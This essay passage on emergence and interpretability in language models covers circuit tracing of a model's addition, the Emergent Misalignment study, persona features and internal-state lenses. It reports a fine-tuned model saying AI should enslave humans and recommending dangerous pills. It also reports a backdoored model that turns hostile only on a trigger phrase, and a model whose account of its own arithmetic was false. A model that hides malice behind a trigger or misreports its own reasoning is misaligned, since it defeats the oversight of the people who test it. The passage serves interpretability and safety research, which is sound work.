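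Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT as one of the more promising cases for emergence. This small model learned the board game Othello from lists of legal moves alone. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, although the lists did not describe a board. But another study concluded that this representation was a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the representation caused the model's moves. They judge the evidence for emergence in language models provocative but incomplete.

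Krakauer and colleagues use "emergence" for what makes a good description possible, which is almost the reverse of Ierusalem and Senin's use of it for the surprise that a good description removes. Krakauer and colleagues even accept that engineered systems must have emergence, since engineers need to be able to ignore irrelevant details, as the programmers of the 6502 ignored its transistors. People could describe a system with "zero emergence" in this sense only part by part, which is the opposite of what Ierusalem and Senin wanted.

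Havlík holds that the abilities of language models are emergent whatever the shape of the curve relating performance to scale. He points out that if people had built only large models, they could not call any ability emergent by the 2022 definition, which relies on comparison with smaller models. He argues that although each unit does simple arithmetic, nobody can work out from the units what the whole network will be able to do. People have to train a network to find out what it will learn, which makes its abilities weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

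Some of the support for this argument is weaker than it looks. Havlík cites a finding that changing one starting weight by a ten-billionth can alter a network as much as choosing all the starting weights afresh. But networks with different starting weights often learn to do the same things, so unpredictable weights don't imply unpredictable abilities. All five of Nanda and colleagues' networks, for example, learned the same algorithm for modular addition. Havlík also contrasts networks with step-by-step algorithms, whose execution he considers fully predictable, but the busy beaver machines show that this is not true in any useful sense. And he doubts that anyone could, even in principle, deduce how a network generalises from a detailed account of its units, but Nanda and colleagues did roughly that for their networks.

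Two of these senses matter for whether people can understand a model from its code. One is whether someone with all the code and weights could have foreseen the behaviour, and the other is whether a shorter description can predict it. We can learn little about either from the steepness of a curve.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked for such descriptions inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models, released in October 2024.

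Single units in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second, more readable network to imitate much of the model's internal processing. This network has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which others and removed the connections that mattered little. They then tested the graph by changing the activity in the original model that corresponded to its features.

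When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the graph showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together leading to "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which suggests that it hadn't simply memorised the whole sentence. The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which worked alongside the two-step reasoning.

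For 36 + 59, the graph had two main routes. One combined something near 36 with something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits. It contained a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. This feature works like an entry in a memorised table, and it led to "the sum ends in 5". The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

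The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. Its answer was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, as schools teach. But the graph for this longer conversation contained the same two routes as before and no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add by having its weights adjusted until its answers were right, and nothing in this process required its explanation to match its method.

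Someone at a software company who can't understand a program from its code can ask the programmer, who may still have what Naur called a theory of the program. A language model has no such programmer, and the explanations it generates of its own method can be fluent but wrong.

The feature for the same table entry was also active in academic references, which contain no written sum, when the model was about to predict the year of a journal volume. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the prediction again depends on a 6 and a 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, a specific effect that they could work out beforehand because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

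Other researchers had already found a similar division of labour. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that some layers mainly approximate the size of the answer, while others work out properties such as whether it is odd or even. The layers do this with regular waves, much as the small network did for modular addition.

The account of 36 + 59 is short enough to explain to another person, and it can be used to make a prediction. If the rough estimate were too low by more than a few, the model should give 85, which is off by exactly ten, rather than a near miss such as 94. But the account is incomplete. The readable network only approximates the original, and the researchers added "error nodes" to the graph for whatever it failed to reproduce. They also copied the original model's attention without explaining it, so the graph doesn't show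 why the model attended to particular words. And they don't know how the model recognises that a list of references or a table of astronomical measurements calls for addition.

### When narrow training spreads

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported a case in *Emergent Misalignment* where the behaviour itself was a surprise, whereas with addition people had expected the right answer. They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or the future of humanity.

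The researchers then asked the new model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. For instance, the new model wrote that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, and it suggested dangerous pills to a bored user.

Several comparisons narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so further training on code was not enough to produce it. Nor did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The two cases used identical code but differed in whether supplying it looked like a betrayal. The researchers also trained a model to write flawed code only when the request contained a certain phrase. That model gave hostile answers only when the phrase was present, so someone who tested it without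 the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

Betley and colleagues assembled the examples and chose the training procedure themselves, but they discovered the effect by accident. They didn't have GPT-4o's weights, though having them would hardly have helped predict the effect, since they found a similar one in a model whose weights anyone can download. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated the actual results as very surprising. By the test that Ronald and colleagues proposed for artificial life, this is a clear case of emergence.

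This effect is now better understood. OpenAI's June 2025 paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared the activity inside GPT-4o before and after such training. One feature had become more active, and in ordinary text it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced the hostile answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the original behaviour.

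This explains what changed, but not why training on flawed code should strengthen a whole character rather than a habit of writing flawed code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues addressed that question in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), using bad medical advice instead of code. They could produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine by penalising it during training for changing its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, the model became harmful in general. The general change worked as well on the training examples as the narrow one, but it required a smaller adjustment to the weights and was less sensitive to small disturbances. Training therefore seems to produce the general change because it is easier to reach.

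In hindsight, people can describe the cause in a sentence or two, detect it inside the network and largely reverse it. Anyone who knows the explanation would also expect other kinds of covertly harmful advice to spread in the same way. But they couldn't use it to predict the 20% figure or the particular things the model said, and it doesn't fully explain why the general change is the easier one. Presumably the human-written text in the original training data links secretly harming a user with other kinds of malice. If so, much of the cause lies in that text, which is far too long for anyone to read, and not in the 6,000 examples or the training code.

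### How much of a model people can read

No single figure measures how much of a large model's behaviour researchers can explain. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This doesn't mean they explained a quarter of the model's behaviour, because they chose the prompts and, as they stress, captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms even in the successful cases they published.

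Attempts to explain how language models compute their outputs have had patchy results, as a study of rhyming poetry shows. After a line ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it had written any of the next line, and then wrote a line that ended in "rabbit". Suppressing these features changed the ending. The researchers had expected the model to improvise and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, however, and couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the others or their tool had missed the plan.

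In April 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and he expected there to be millions. He still set a goal for such methods to reliably detect most problems with models by 2027. In their own announcement, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the researchers acknowledge that they don't understand how models do most of what they do.

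Interventions are the best test of any such explanation, but they can also mislead in large models. Quanta Magazine reports that when researchers switched off one part of a model, other parts sometimes took over its function. An experimenter could then wrongly conclude that the disabled part had never mattered. Researchers have also found that editing one part of a model can change its answer about a fact even when the fact is stored elsewhere.

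Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025 by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, describes small language models in which almost all of the weights were forced to be zero. With so few connections left, each unit tends to have a clearer role. The researchers could follow the whole process by which one model closed a piece of text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. A few units detected the opening quotation mark and whether it was single or double, and an attention head then copied this information to the end of the text. For simple tasks like this, the relevant circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

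Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. Software engineers similarly accept some inefficiency to keep the parts of a program separate. These models also don't directly explain the ones people already use. Still, they show that some of the difficulty of understanding networks comes from how people train them and isn't inherent in predicting text.

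### Words that the model doesn't write

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a method that aims to read only one part of a model's processing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* asks which internal states a model is ready to put into words. At each layer, the model's state is a long list of numbers, *h*. The later layers turn it into a final state, *h*_final, from which the model calculates a score for each possible next token. The researchers measured how a small change in *h* affects *h*_final, both at the current token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

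*J* = average of ∂*h*_final/∂*h*

Multiplying a state by *J* and then applying the model's usual scoring step produces a ranked list of words that the state would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later. The averaging separates a general readiness to mention something from what the model is about to write in one particular text. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the mathematical name for *J*.

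In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the copied sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". None of these words appeared in the output. In another experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer", and when the researchers replaced the soccer component of the model's state with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

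They also tested whether such components have a special role. They measured the model's full representations of various concepts and split each representation into a word-like part, which a few of the lens's word directions could reproduce, and a remainder. The word-like part made up only 6–7% of the representation's variance. Exchanging it brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while exchanging the remainder, scaled to the same strength, did so in only 5%. The remainder's effect disappeared when the researchers also prevented it from influencing the word-like part later on.

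People can therefore learn a lot from these components about what a model is about to report, but the components are a small part of its activity, never more than 10% of the variance at any layer. Anthropic says that when these components were blocked, Claude could still hold a normal conversation, recall simple facts and use correct grammar, but lost its more complex forms of reasoning. In another experiment, the lens did not show a grammatical rule that the model was following. Given a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective, the model supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked the model to name the part of speech.

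The lens is also limited to concepts that have a single token of their own, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. It can show that the model has reached "nine" without showing how it squared 3. Its results are therefore consistent with the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed its own addition, since a model may be able to report a result but not the steps that produced it.

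A partial description of the algorithmic level may still help with cases like the insecure code. When the researchers applied the lens to a model they knew was disposed to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick". They also used their account to predict that training one behaviour would change another. They reasoned that if a model's silent reasoning passes through things it might say, then changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it behaves when uninterrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour in the original, uninterrupted situations improved, although they had not trained that behaviour directly, and most of the improvement vanished when they removed the new words from its internal state. Betley and colleagues had found their result by accident, whereas these researchers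 predicted theirs from a partial description of the algorithmic level.

### Is there a short description to find?

Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a network that recognises objects has a compact description, and a language model has to encode far more information. Results from Lindsey and colleagues give this doubt some support. They report "massive complexity underlying the model's responses even in relatively simple contexts", as quoted by Krakauer and colleagues. In some medical cases, they found a readable chain from symptoms to a likely diagnosis to the next question. In others, many rules of thumb operated side by side, some medically sounder than others. When the model suggested asking a man with swollen ankles about chest pain, the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether it was weighing two diagnoses against each other. A faithful account of such a case may have to be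 a long list of rules.

Some of the concepts a model uses may also have no human equivalent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if the model relies on it but nobody could translate it into terms that people understand. If important behaviour depends on many such concepts, even a short description might be useless to us.

A model can contain a huge number of facts and still have short descriptions of how it uses them. Nobody can deduce that Oakland is in California from the fact that Dallas is in Texas, so any complete account has to list both. But "find the state, then find its capital" describes what the model does with either city, and it correctly predicted the effect of exchanging one state for another. People understand a payroll program in the same way, without memorising the salaries. This fits Guest and colleagues' comparison of networks to databases better than most of the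 evidence does. Unlike with the payroll program, though, nobody could have found the two steps, or the shortcut alongside them, by reading the training code.

Those who think partial descriptions are enough can also point to what people use them for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying among researchers that people only ever interpret a neural network to a given level of precision. Steering a model may require only a rough account, while guaranteeing its behaviour requires a very exact one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore offer a weaker version of their conjecture, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems rather than all of it. They don't claim to have evidence for either version.

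For many purposes, this seems a reasonable standard. The OpenAI researchers found the feature behind GPT-4o's hostile answers and weakened it without needing to understand the whole model. But they already knew that something was wrong and roughly what to look for. Ruling out a fault that nobody has noticed is much harder, because it could be in the part of the model that the description leaves out. The model that became hostile only after a certain phrase would have passed every ordinary test, and a method that covers a tenth of the activity, or a quarter of the prompts, can't show that no other phrase has the same effect.
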